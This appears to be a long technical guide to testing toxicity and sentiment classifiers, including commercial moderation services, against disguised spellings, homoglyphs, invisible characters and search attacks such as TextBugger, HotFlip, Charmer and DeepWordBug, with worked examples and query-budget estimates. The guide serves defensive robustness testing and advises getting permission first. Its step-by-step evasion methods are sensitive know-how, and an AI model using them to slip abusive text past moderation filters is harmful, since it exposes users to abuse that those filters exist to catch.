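*NoisyHate* is the easiest collection to start with because anyone can download it. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) took toxic comments from the Civil Comments archive, used a BERT model to find an influential word in each, and replaced that word with a variant from ANTHRO. Five crowdworkers judged each result. After the researchers removed responses in which workers failed to identify the altered word, 1,707 of the 2,120 altered sentences remained, and the workers rated 1,339 of those as good.

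The workers were most accepting of capitals that add a second meaning, as in "repubLIEcans", and kept 88.8% of them. They rejected more than 30% of the sentences with special characters or missing letters, probably because these changes remove letters that readers need.

*NoisyHate* has some limits as a test set. The altered words come from real writers, but a program put them into the sentences. Ye and colleagues deliberately sampled more of the rarer types of alteration, so the mix doesn't reflect how often people use each one. Two of the five types change only capitalization, which can't affect a service that converts text to lower case. Every sentence is toxic, so a classifier could score perfectly by flagging everything.

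CrypText is a larger and more flexible collection from much the same team. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of over two million words and variants, grouped under more than 400,000 sounds. A crawler adds new ones from social media. A user can look up the variants of a word or have the system alter a chosen share of the words in a text. Access requires a token from the team. Ye and colleagues warn that CrypText picks the words to alter at random, so it may change "I" or "those" and leave the insult intact.

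In CrypText's data, 46% of tweets found by searching for "vaccine" were negative, but the share rose to 61% when the search also included altered spellings such as "vac-cine". People often respell a contested word to mock it, so a classifier that discards the altered spelling may lose a clue to the writer's opinion.

*HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short test sentences, includes 760 with altered spelling or spacing. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose the tests by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. The altered sentences cover swapped letters, missing letters, missing spaces between words, added spaces between letters, and digits in place of letters. *HateCheck* also has many harmless sentences, such as insults aimed at cauliflower, but none of its five spelling tests uses them, so a classifier that treated every odd spelling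 as hateful would pass all five.

Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, dealt with this problem by altering toxic and harmless comments in the same ways. But they kept only texts that had already fooled a detector, so the resulting 38,000 are less suitable for estimating how often a change works.

### Invisible and reordering characters

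*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) studies changes that a reader can't see or can barely see. The attacks exploit the difference between the codes a computer stores and the text it displays. They can insert characters that take up no space on screen, or replace letters with homoglyphs, which are different characters that look the same or nearly the same. They can also use control characters meant for mixing left-to-right and right-to-left scripts to display letters in a different order from the stored one, or a backspace character to hide the letter before it.

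Invisible characters were the weakest of the four kinds of change against toxicity and sentiment models. Boucher and colleagues applied up to five changes to each of 250 toxic sentences and tested them on an open toxicity classifier from IBM. Homoglyphs, reordering and hidden deletions reduced its performance by up to 75%, but invisible characters had no effect. They also had no effect on an open model that sorts text by emotion, although they did harm a translation model. This is probably because the tokenizers of the unaffected models dropped them.

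This result covers only three invisible characters and a few models. *Fall of Giants* (2021) lists 24 characters that can serve the same purpose, and a tokenizer may drop some and keep others. Invisible characters are therefore worth including in a small share of the test cases, even though they are fairly simple to remove before classification.

Such a test is worth running only if the characters reach both the classifier and the reader. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible characters and homoglyphs survived being sent by text message and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. A website may behave differently, so the tester can post a few harmless examples through its comment form and compare the stored text with the original. Hidden deletions are the least likely to matter, because most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker would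 usually have to send the deletion codes directly.

### A test set for a comment section

Most of the changes tested should be deliberate, because people who want to insult someone on a moderated site have a reason to disguise their words. For an English-language site, a good set would include respelling by sound, punctuation inside words, masking, split words and repeated letters, plus look-alike and invisible characters if the site lets them through. Typing slips need only a small group, to show whether the classifier misses insults that nobody tried to hide.

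The best source of spellings is the site's own archive of removed comments. A tester can take the words that moderators most often object to and search the archive for spellings that sound similar and are a few character edits away, which is ANTHRO's method on a small scale. CrypText or *NoisyHate* can supply spellings that the archive lacks.

It makes sense to test roughly equal numbers of each kind of change, so that even the rarer kinds give a usable result. The results can then be weighted by how common each kind is on the site. Suppose a classifier misses 60% of respellings by sound and 10% of swaps. The plain average is 35%, but if the two kinds occur in the proportions that Wang and colleagues found, the classifier misses about 55% of the altered comments.

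The first texts should each contain only one kind of change, because a failure is otherwise hard to explain. Later texts can combine changes, as in the Korean collection, which applies two, three and four rules to make its easy, normal and hard texts. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) give some idea of how much a tester can alter a text before it stops making sense. They altered between about 10% and 50% of each of 20 false statements about COVID-19. At every level, GPT-4o-mini could still restore most words respelt by letter or sound, but when a single unfamiliar code word replaced an ordinary one, it recovered the original only 40% of the time. People should still check the heavily altered texts, because these results come from a language model, not human readers.

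Half the set should be harmless comments with the same changes. Many people write "sooo" or mask a swear word out of politeness, and *Data interference* (2025) notes that homoglyphs are widespread on social media, where people and brands use typefaces to build an identity.

### A test set for product reviews

Most reviewers want the software to classify their reviews correctly. Even someone paid to attack a rival's product wants the review to count as negative, and so has no reason to disguise "terrible". The main risk is ordinary error, so the test needs a different mix of changes: missing letters, neighbouring-key typos, swapped letters, missing spaces, phonetic misspellings and letters repeated for emphasis. The typing rules in TextBugger are most realistic here, provided the tester removes the limit on swaps and discards results such as "food" for "good".

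The changes should target the words that decide the opinion, including short ones. Negations need particular attention because a classifier may miss the "not" in "nto good" or "notgood" but still detect the "good". The set should contain similar numbers of favourable, unfavourable and mixed reviews, since an error in either direction misleads the seller. Real reviews with their original mistakes are better than invented ones if a tester has enough of them, and a corrected copy of each can serve as the seed text.

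Deliberate changes still need a small, separate group. A reviewer may write "cr*p" to get past a profanity filter, or respell a brand name as a joke. If the shop holds back negative reviews, annoyed customers also have a reason to disguise their complaints, so punctuation inside words and look-alike characters should move into the main set.

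## Testing with full access to the model

A white-box test is the most thorough way to look for damaging edits. The tester can use the model's gradients to find the words that most affect its output, instead of guessing, and can run the model as often as the hardware allows.

### Who has full access

A vendor's staff have full access to their commercial service, but customers have full access only to models they run on their own machines. *ContiGuard* (2026), a study of disguised toxic comments, tested several such models, including ToxicBERT and three versions of the Detoxify classifier, alongside Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. Attackers can download these models too, so a company that uses one should assume they will run their own white-box tests. Li and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its opponents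 know how it works.

Testing with full access aims to approximate the worst case, which is the most harmful change within some limit, such as two character edits. A black-box tester with a few hundred queries may never try that change, but an attacker with more time or luck might. White-box testers can miss it too, because they can't try every possible change. Each example they find proves a weakness, but the model may still have weaknesses if they find none.

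Gradients reflect only the model, not any processing that happens before it. If the service cleans up text before classifying it, the tester should run the finished examples through the whole system, because the clean-up may undo the edits.

### TextBugger step by step

TextBugger has a white-box version, which uses the edit types described in the previous section. It starts with a text that the model classifies correctly and proceeds as follows:

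1. For each word, compute the partial derivative of the predicted class's score. This measures how much the score would respond to a tiny change in the word's vector.
2. Sort the words by this measure, most influential first.
3. Make one candidate edit of each type to the first word, score the text with each, and keep the edit that lowers the predicted class's score most.
4. Compare the new text with the original. If their similarity has fallen to the limit (0.8 in the paper, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning), give up on this text.
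5. If the label has changed, stop and record a success. Otherwise, keep the edit and repeat from step 3 with the next word.

Li and colleagues write step 1 as a single derivative for each word, but their word vectors have 300 components, and each component has its own derivative. One way to combine these derivatives is to take the length of the gradient vector, which is how Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) rank words in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*.

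In an invented example, a sentiment model labels a review negative if its negative score is above 0.5, and it gives "The plot is dull and the acting is terrible" a score of 0.96. The gradient is largest for "terrible" (0.42), followed by "dull" (0.31), and no other word exceeds 0.06. The tester has switched off word replacement, so only character edits remain.

| Word | Candidate | Negative score | Result |
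|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | terible | 0.81 | |
| terrible | terrilbe | 0.74 | |
| terrible | terr1ble | 0.66 | Kept; similarity 0.93, still negative |
| dull | dul | 0.52 | |
| dull | du ll | 0.47 | |
| dull | du1l | 0.39 | Kept; similarity 0.88, now positive |

TextBugger restricts added spaces and swaps by word length, which leaves three candidates for each word. The search succeeds after two edits. With a minimum similarity of 0.9, the search would have failed even though the label changed, because the program checks similarity before it checks the label.

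TextBugger uses the gradient only to decide the order in which it edits words. It chooses each edit by running the model on the text with each candidate edit applied, which makes the choice reliable but limits how many candidates it can try. It tries three of the more than 400 single-typo misspellings of "terrible", and it never goes back to improve an earlier choice. So if TextBugger fails to change the model's classification of a text, a different misspelling of the same word might still change it.

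### Random and targeted edits

Li and colleagues ran this procedure on three kinds of model they had trained themselves. Logistic regression adds up weighted evidence from the text, a convolutional network (CNN) detects informative short runs of words, and an LSTM processes the words in order while keeping a running memory. For comparison, they edited 10% of the words in each text at random.

| Texts | Model | Accuracy before edits | Flipped by random edits | Flipped by TextBugger | Words TextBugger changed |
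|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Logistic regression | 73.7% | 2.1% | 92.7% | 6.1% |
| Short film reviews | CNN | 78.1% | 1.5% | 85.1% | 9.8% |
| Short film reviews | LSTM | 80.1% | 1.8% | 80.2% | 10.2% |
| Long film reviews | Logistic regression | 82.1% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 4.9% |
| Long film reviews | CNN | 89.4% | 1.3% | 90.5% | 4.2% |
| Long film reviews | LSTM | 90.7% | 0.8% | 86.7% | 6.9% |
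| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | Logistic regression | 88.5% | 1.4% | 92.3% | 10.3% |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | CNN | 93.5% | 0.5% | 82.5% | 10.8% |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | LSTM | 90.7% | 0.9% | 94.8% | 9.5% |

These figures come from the paper's main white-box results for sentiment and toxicity. Its transfer table, which shows how often the same examples fool other models and commercial services, repeats the white-box rates with three differences. It lists 82.1% for the CNN and 88.2% for the LSTM on short reviews, and 86.6% for the LSTM on long reviews. The eight-point difference for the LSTM on short reviews may be a misprint. All the TextBugger rates come from attacks that use some word replacements as well as misspellings.

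On the long reviews, random editing changed about 22 words per review and flipped the classification of at most 2.7% of reviews, while TextBugger changed between 9 and 15 words and flipped at least 86.7%. Random edits probably do so little because they rarely alter all the words that matter. If a classification depends on two words and an attacker has to alter both, editing a tenth of the words at random will alter both in only about one text in a hundred.

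*Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) gives a geometric version of this argument. To a first approximation, an edit changes the model's error only to the extent that it moves the text's vectors along the gradient. These vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and random noise has little effect on average. Real typos don't move the vectors in random directions, so this is more of an intuition than a proof.

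The table doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the right words, because the random method gets one attempt at each text, while TextBugger tries several edits per word and checks the label after each one it keeps. The test by Sun and colleagues described earlier is a cleaner comparison, because it used one typo of the same kind each time. A typo in the most influential word lowered BERT's accuracy roughly three times as much as one in a random word. The choice of word clearly matters, but much of TextBugger's advantage probably comes from its repeated attempts.

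A test with random typos therefore shows how a service will handle careless writers, but reveals very little about how it will handle someone trying to fool it. If a shop's reviews all had a typo in every tenth word, the typos would cause a model like these to misclassify perhaps one or two reviews in a hundred. The shop might accept that, but the same model could fail on nearly every comment from a determined abuser.

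An ordinary user doesn't need gradients to find the right words to disguise. In negative reviews, Li and colleagues' method ranked words like "awful", "stupid", "worst" and "terrible" highest, and anyone could have picked those out. So an ordinary user's disguised insult is closer to a targeted edit than to a random one, even if the user knows nothing about the model.

Random errors do more harm when a text is very short, because almost any typo hits a word that matters. Cohen and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT, to identify how two words are related in meaning. Its accuracy fell from 89.8% on clean pairs to 68.5% with a doubled letter, 60.7% with a missing letter and 56.8% with swapped letters. A shop that classifies one-line reviews or review titles should therefore take typing errors more seriously than the film-review results suggest.

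Random edits also do more harm when there are many of them. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested a model that chooses the right option for a text. Replacing 10% of the characters with Cyrillic look-alikes reduced the number of right answers by 5.7%, while replacing every letter that has a look-alike reduced it by 57%. An attacker who can use invisible or near-invisible changes may not need to choose which characters to change.

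### HotFlip's shortcut

Gradients can also help choose the edit itself. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this for models that read individual characters. Such a model can represent each character as a list with one entry per letter of the alphabet, where the entry for the letter present is 1 and all the others are 0. Changing the letter a to b turns a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's from 0 to 1.

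The gradient gives the slope of the loss for every entry, where the loss is a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct label. HotFlip therefore estimates the effect of the change by subtracting one slope from the other:

estimated change in loss = gradient at b − gradient at a

Suppose that, at the second "r" of "terrible", the gradient is −0.4 for "r", 0.1 for "t" and 0.7 for "v". The estimated increase in loss is 0.5 for "tertible" and 1.1 for "tervible", so HotFlip ranks "tervible" higher.

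HotFlip uses a single gradient calculation to cover every letter in every position. A 200-character comment with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible single-character substitutions. Trying them all would take 13,800 runs of the model, while HotFlip needs one forward run to compute the loss and one backward run to compute the gradient. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of substitutions, since all the later letters in the word move by one place.

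HotFlip uses a beam search to find several edits that work well together. It keeps the most promising partly edited texts (ten in the main experiment), recomputes the gradient for each, and extends them by one more edit. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on a character-based model that sorts news stories into four topics, allowing changes to up to 10% of the characters. The attack changed the model's classification of 98% of the stories. In a smaller sample, it needed to change about 4% of the characters on average. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's centenary made the model reclassify it from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

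Character-based models can still mistake a misspelling for a different word, which limits the advantage described earlier. After HotFlip changed "local" to "loral", the model's internal representation of "loral" was closest to those of "moral" and "coral".

### Where the estimate fails

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but replacing a letter swaps one vector for another. The loss may curve or level off between the two, so the gradient may poorly predict the effect of the replacement. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models handle badly, reduces this problem by considering only replacements whose vectors are close to the original.

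*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) tested the gradient's estimates in an attack that replaces whole tokens in documents to mislead a search system. The token ranked first by the gradient was the best replacement only 9% of the time, but the best one was in the top ten 58% of the time. *ADAPT* (2026), which searches for text that strongly activates particular features inside a language model, also found many useful replacements that the gradient had ranked poorly. These tests didn't involve single letters, so the percentages may be different for misspellings. The results still suggest using the gradient to make a shortlist and then running the model on every candidate in it.

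Gradients can also mislead the tester about which words matter. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a sentiment model altered so that its gradients pointed to the first word of each text. HotFlip then wasted its first edit on that word. One replacement had changed the original model's prediction for 31.7% of texts, but changing a similar share on the altered model took two. The altered model was no more robust, although a tester who relied on HotFlip might have thought it was.

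The biggest obstacle is that word-piece models have no entry for each letter, so there is no gradient for changing one. A one-letter edit can also change several tokens at once. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compared character and word edits at the same noise rate on five tokenizers, and the character edits changed the token sequence about six to ten times as much. Part of this difference is probably because changing one character in ten affects far more than one word in ten. A small edit to the text is therefore often a large change to the model's input, and HotFlip's estimate is least reliable for large changes.

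Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing word pieces instead of letters. Their method, CWBA, splits an influential word into at least three pieces and uses gradients to find replacements for the middle ones. It penalizes replacements that differ from the original pieces in appearance or length. Cohen and colleagues list the possible single-character variants of a text, look up the vectors for each, and use the gradient to estimate which variant would raise the loss most. They designed this method to produce training examples, but a tester could also use it to shortlist variants.

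### Charmer and other direct searches

Because the estimate is so unreliable for word-piece models, a tester with enough computing power may do better without gradients. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, Charmer. It puts a space at each possible position in the text, one at a time, and measures how much the loss changes. It keeps the 20 most sensitive positions and tries every available character in each, as well as deletions. It then makes the edit that raises the loss most and repeats until the label changes or it reaches a limit, usually ten edits.

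Charmer needs many runs of the model. A typical sentence in the researchers' sentiment test had about 214 positions, so with an alphabet of 70 characters, each edit would need around 1,600 runs. Charmer uses only the model's output, so in principle someone could run it against a paid service, but it suits testers who don't have to pay for each query. On the researchers' own hardware, attacking BERT took 1.3 seconds per sentence on average. They also tried a gradient-based version, which did worse.

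The next table gives the results on short film reviews. RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT, and Llama 2 here is the seven-billion-parameter chat version. The Llama 2 results come from a faster form of Charmer that tries only one position at a time.

| Method | BERT: flipped | BERT: average edits | RoBERTa: flipped | RoBERTa: average edits | Llama 2: flipped | Llama 2: average edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
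| TextBugger | 68.5% | 6.0 | 61.1% | 6.9 | 41.9% | 9.0 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.4% | 3.7 | 84.3% | 4.6 | 50.8% | 5.2 |
| CWBA | 72.9% | 8.6 | 49.8% | 8.9 | – | – |
| Charmer | 100% | 1.5 | 99.5% | 1.8 | 95.5% | 2.6 |

Charmer flipped the classification of nearly every review on both BERT and Llama 2, though it needed slightly more edits for Llama 2. A tester who had used only TextBugger would have concluded that Llama 2 resists most attacks and is more robust than BERT, but that apparent advantage was mostly due to TextBugger's weaker search.

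Charmer can change any character, so it could turn one real word into another, and some of its successes may not be fair. The researchers therefore also tested it on BERT with stricter rules. It could edit each word only once, could not change first or last letters or very short words, and could use only lower-case English letters. It still changed BERT's label for 96.7% of reviews, with 1.9 edits on average.

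Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these results don't show how often Charmer would succeed against the best current models. Tsuji and colleagues found that larger models recover better from typos, but they didn't search for the most harmful ones. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) searches step by step for errors that make a language model reason wrongly, but considers only plausible typing mistakes, such as neighbouring keys, missing letters and extra spaces. A shop could use a search like this to find the most harmful typos that honest customers might make.

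### How close a search comes to the worst case

The only way to be sure of the worst case is to try every possible edit. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) did this for one edit on small convolutional models that read characters. One film-review sentence could have up to 33,742 variants. Across twelve combinations of dataset and training method, Charmer's figure for accuracy under attack was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the one from exhaustive search.

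With two edits, there are hundreds of millions of variants, and the exhaustive search took too long. The researchers instead compute a certificate, a mathematical proof that no text within a given edit distance would change the label. They calculate the most that a single edit could change the gap between the top two classes' scores. If one edit can change the gap by at most 0.1 and the gap is 0.25, two edits can't flip the label.

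A search may not find every harmful edit, so it gives an upper limit on the true accuracy under attack. Certificates give a lower limit, because a text without a proof may still be safe. For one of the film-review models, Charmer reduced accuracy from 69.7% to 26.1% with two edits, but the certificates covered only 1.8% of the reviews, so the true accuracy under attack could be anywhere from 1.8% to 26.1%.

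These certificates don't yet work for transformers, the type of model that includes BERT and Llama, partly because of how tokenizers combine characters. For those models, a white-box tester usually has only the upper limit on accuracy under attack. If a search leaves 26% of texts correctly classified, the report should give that accuracy as "at most 26%" and name the search method and the number of edits it allowed.

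## Testing through the service's interface alone

Most customers of a commercial service can only run black-box tests. They can still search for damaging edits much as a white-box tester does, but every attempt requires a query, and the vendor decides how many queries they may send and how much information each response contains.

### Permission, limits and output

The tester should first make sure the tests are permitted. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* tells customers to check that the service works for their application, and Google recommends a thorough evaluation for each use. But this advice concerns whether a service suits the customer, and a vendor may object to a systematic search for ways past its classifier. If the current terms don't clearly allow such a search, the tester should ask for written permission. Testing through someone else's comment form also requires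 that site's permission. OpenAI suggests that customers of its moderation service might act against accounts that submit flagged content, and a tester's account would look much like an abuser's.

The tester also needs to know what the service returns and how much text it accepts. The table covers five services still on sale and draws on documentation including AWS's *Trust and safety*, Google's *Cloud Natural Language pricing*, Microsoft's *Harm categories* and OpenAI's *omni-moderation*.

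| Service | Output | Limits and charges |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend, toxicity | A score for each of seven categories and for overall toxicity | English only; up to ten texts per request, each up to 1 KB |
| Google text moderation | A confidence score for each category | One text per request; charges per 100 characters, with 50,000 free units a month |
| Microsoft Content Safety | A severity level for each category, from 0 to 7 or only 0, 2, 4 and 6 | Up to 10,000 characters per text; 5 requests a second on the lower tier, 1,000 per ten seconds on the standard one |
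| Microsoft sentiment analysis | A label and scores for the whole text and for each sentence | Customers can fix the model version or run the service on their own premises |
| OpenAI moderation | A yes-or-no flag, plus a score from 0 to 1 for each category | Free; 250 requests a minute and 5,000 a day on the lowest tier |

Detailed scores make a search much easier. In AWS's example, "You are so obtuse" scores 0.92 for insult and 0.72 for overall toxicity. If an edit lowered the insult score to 0.85, the tester would know that it had some effect. A severity level might not change, especially on Microsoft's shorter scale, which reports levels 4 and 5 both as 4. It makes sense to test with the full scale, even if the customer's site uses the short one. If a service returns several scores, the tester should track the one the customer applies a threshold to.

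OpenAI's lowest tier allows 250 requests a minute, but it also has a limit of 10,000 tokens a minute. A 200-word comment is perhaps 270 tokens, so the tester could send only about 37 such comments a minute.

The model should stay the same throughout a test. OpenAI plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously, but it also offers a dated version from September 2024. Google's moderation service lets customers choose between two model versions, according to its reference page, *Method*. Microsoft's sentiment service uses the latest model unless the customer specifies another. Anyone choosing that service should also ask how long it will last, because Microsoft's documentation for China lists it as a legacy capability.

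### Finding the words that matter

TextBugger's black-box version finds influential words by deleting them. Li and colleagues describe the search roughly as follows:

1. Split the text into sentences and score each one separately. Drop any sentence whose label differs from that of the whole text, and sort the rest by score.
2. Take the highest-scoring sentence. Delete one of its words at a time and score the text again. The drop in score is the word's importance.
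3. Edit the words in order of importance, testing the candidate edits for each word as in the white-box version.
4. If the label still hasn't changed, go on to the next sentence.

The check that the text still resembles the original can run on the tester's own computer, so it costs no queries.

Suppose a service gives "The plot is dull and the acting is terrible" a negative score of 0.96. The score falls to 0.78 without "terrible", 0.90 without "dull" and 0.95 without "plot". The three words therefore have importances of 0.18, 0.06 and 0.01, and the tester edits "terrible" first.

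Deleting one word at a time can underestimate the influence of words that affect the score in the same way. If a review calls a film both "awful" and "terrible", either word may be enough to keep the score near 1, so deleting just one changes little. When no single deletion has much effect, the tester can try deleting two strong words together.

Scoring sentences first saves many queries. The next table shows the number of queries for a review of ten 20-word sentences, assuming that the search edits three words, all in the same sentence, and tries five edits on each word.

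| Texts sent | Sentences first | Every word ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 1 | 1 |
| Separate sentences | 10 | – |
| Review with one word deleted | 20 | 200 |
| Review with a candidate edit | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 46 | 216 |

Without TextBugger's word replacements, the totals fall to at most 43 and 213 queries.

The saving shrinks if the search has to go beyond the first sentence, since each further sentence adds 20 deletions. If the search has to cover all ten sentences, scoring them separately first takes ten more queries than ranking every word from the start. Scoring sentences separately can also miss an opinion that depends on context. "It lasted two days" is a complaint about a battery, but a service may label the sentence neutral on its own, and then the search drops it.

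The computation needed for Li and colleagues' search grows in proportion to the length of the text, because longer texts have more sentences, although they say it grows more slowly. An extra 20-word sentence may add only one query instead of 20. In their tests on Google, IBM and Microsoft, the search took less than 100 seconds for texts of up to 200 words.

Microsoft's sentiment service returns the sentence scores together with the score for the whole text, which reduces the 46 queries to 36. It also derives the overall label from the sentences. It labels a text "mixed" if at least one sentence is positive and at least one is negative, so turning a single sentence positive can change a negative review to mixed. Making the review positive would require changing every negative sentence.

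Billing rules also affect the cost of testing. Google rounds each request up to a multiple of 100 characters for moderation and 1,000 for sentiment. At about six characters per word, including the space, a 200-word comment uses 12 moderation units. The free monthly allowance would cover about 110 such comments if the tester scores sentences first, but only 19 if the tester ranks every word. For sentiment, a short sentence costs as much as a 1,000-character text, so sending sentences separately saves less money than it does for moderation. A 200-word comment is slightly too long for Amazon's toxicity service, so the tester would have to split it.

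### DeepWordBug

DeepWordBug ranks every word in the text, then edits the top ones without trying alternatives. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest version, which replaces each word in turn with the unknown token and measures the drop in score. The attack then makes random misspellings in the highest-ranked words until it reaches a fixed number of edits. For the 200-word review, this takes 201 queries for the ranking and one to check the result.

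Customers can't insert a service's unknown token directly, so they would have to use a nonsense word or delete the word instead.

Gao and colleagues also tried ranking words by how much the score changes as the text grows. The "head" score compares the text up to and including a word with the text before that word. The "tail" score does the same from the other end. A recurrent network reads words in order, so one run gives the head scores for all the words. A service returns only its final answer, so every partial text would be a separate query, and using both scores on the 200-word review would take about 400 queries.

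They compared these rankings on eight collections of text, four of which were product or business reviews. The table shows the average relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 45% counts as 50%.

| How the attack chose what to edit | Word-based LSTM | Character-based CNN |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| By gradient | 16.5% | 22.1% |
| By replacing one token | 63.0% | 48.6% |
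| By head score | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| By tail score | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| By head and tail scores | 64.4% | 30.4% |

The 16.5% average seems to include a misprint. On one collection, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 48.5%, a relative loss of 46%, but the paper reports 10%. Correcting this raises the average to about 21%, still far below the losses from the black-box rankings. Testers may therefore lose little by choosing words without gradients, though the comparison covers only one way of using them.

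Replacing one token at a time looks like the safest choice for a customer who doesn't know what model a service uses. It was close to the best method on the word-based model and clearly the best on the character-based one.

These attacks made up to 30 edits per text. The news stories averaged only 41 words, so the attack on the word-based model could misspell most of the words in a story, and people might struggle to read the result. Amazon reviews in one collection are a fairer test because they averaged 83 words. On those reviews, the word-based model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 36.2% when the attack chose words by the combined ranking, but only to 93.9% when it chose them at random.

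The type of misspelling made little difference on the word-based model, because nearly every misspelling produced the same unknown token. A tester can check for this early by sending several misspellings of one important word. If they all get exactly the same score, one edit per word is probably enough, and the search then needs 34 queries instead of 46.

Li and colleagues ran DeepWordBug and TextBugger on nine online sentiment services. On long film reviews, DeepWordBug took 5 to 15 times as long and changed fewer labels on every service. The gap in time was smaller on short reviews, which have fewer words to rank. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested both methods on BERT, however, DeepWordBug changed the labels of more reviews, possibly because their versions of the two programs followed different rules. A test report should therefore name the version of the software as well as the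 method.

### When only the label comes back

Some interfaces don't return a score. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), a study of image classifiers, describes a setting in which an online API gives the attacker only the most likely label. None of the five services in the table is this restrictive, but a website that uses one of them may show an outside tester only whether it accepted or rejected a comment.

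Word ranking stops working when the service returns only a label. If deleting "terrible" lowers a negative score from 0.96 to 0.78, the label is still negative, just as it is after deleting "plot", so every word appears unimportant. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018), which deals with images, explains mathematically that the output jumps from one label to another, leaving no gradual slope to follow.

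A tester can misspell many words at once until the label changes, then correct them one at a time, putting a misspelling back only if the original label returns. With 20 misspelled words, one pass takes 20 queries and usually leaves a much shorter list of edits, though correcting the words in a different order might have left an even shorter one. If the label never changes, the method fails and the tester learns very little.

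Hiding scores makes each query less informative. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, while an eight-level severity scale can carry three bits and a score with three decimal places can carry nearly ten. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (2020) presented label-only image attacks that used fewer than 1,000 queries as something new.

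Text attacks can need similar numbers of queries. *TextHacker* (2022) compared five label-only methods on a BERT model that classifies long film reviews. Two of them, a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation (PSO), did poorly with up to 2,000 queries and improved rapidly with more. The other three did much better within that limit. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 46 and 216 queries above, because the attacks work differently, but they suggest that a tester without scores should plan for several times as many queries. A service may also cut off anyone who sends so many in a short time.

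### Metamorphic testing

A fixed list of altered texts requires no search and works as well with labels as with scores. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. They use it when a program's correct output is hard to establish, and instead specify how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. Here, a text and its misspelt version should get the same label.

Wang and colleagues built MTTM on this principle, using the kinds of changes they had found in real messages. The program first sends the service messages that people have labelled toxic and discards those the service misses. For Perspective, 1,306 of 1,633 abusive messages remained. MTTM then applies one kind of change at a time to the important words, sends each altered message once, and counts an error if the service no longer labels it toxic.

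MTTM chooses which words to alter without querying the service. It uses TF-IDF, a standard statistic, to find the 20 words most typical of each collection of toxic messages compared with ordinary text. Longer lists exposed more errors, up to about 40 words. Altering only half of the listed words in each message exposed considerably fewer errors, probably because the service could still recognize the message as toxic from the others.

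Testing six kinds of change on 1,306 seed texts would take 9,469 queries, including the first pass through all 1,633 messages. At OpenAI's limit of 5,000 a day, that is about two days. A 46-query search on every seed text would take about 60,000 queries, or 12 days.

Wang and colleagues also compared MTTM with two search methods, PSO and BAE, on their own BERT-based abuse detector. PSO took 605 times as long as MTTM and found errors in 65.0% of cases, while BAE took 72.5 times as long and found errors in 47.8%. Most of MTTM's changes fooled the model in more than 85% of cases.

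The comparison probably makes searching look worse than it needs to. Both methods replace whole words with similar ones, which often turns one insult into another. They also seem to use far more queries than TextBugger, which Wang and colleagues didn't include in this test. Because Wang and colleagues ran the model on their own hardware, the ratios don't show how long either approach would take on a service with network delays and request limits.

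A fixed list also helps anyone choosing between vendors, because every service can receive the same texts. A search produces different texts for each service, so differences in the results may partly reflect how well each search went. But a fixed list includes only one variant for each text and kind of change. A service that recognises "terrilbe" may still miss "terirble", which a determined user would find by trying again.

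A service can give a message and its misspelt version the same label and be wrong about both, as when it misses an insult in each. MTTM avoids this by using only toxic messages that the service caught before they were misspelt. Applying the same method to harmless messages, which MTTM left out, would show whether odd spellings cause false alarms.

A tester can combine the two approaches by sending the fixed list first, then searching for damaging edits to a sample of the texts that survived. Searching 100 of them at 46 queries each would take 4,600 queries, within a day's allowance on OpenAI's lowest tier.

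### Making the examples on another model

Testers can also search for adversarial texts using their own model, where queries are free, and send only those texts to the service. This depends on transfer, meaning that a text made to fool one model also fools another.

Li and colleagues sent several services the examples they had made with full access to three models. The first table gives the success rates for sentiment. FastText is a free Facebook classifier, which they used with a ready-made sentiment model.

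| Texts | Model used for the search | IBM | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | Logistic regression | 14.5% | 24.8% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Long film reviews | CNN | 21.2% | 31.4% | 20.4% | 20.0% | 25.3% |
| Long film reviews | LSTM | 27.3% | 26.7% | 27.4% | 25.1% | 23.1% |
| Short film reviews | Logistic regression | 22.4% | 39.5% | 31.3% | 29.8% | 19.8% |
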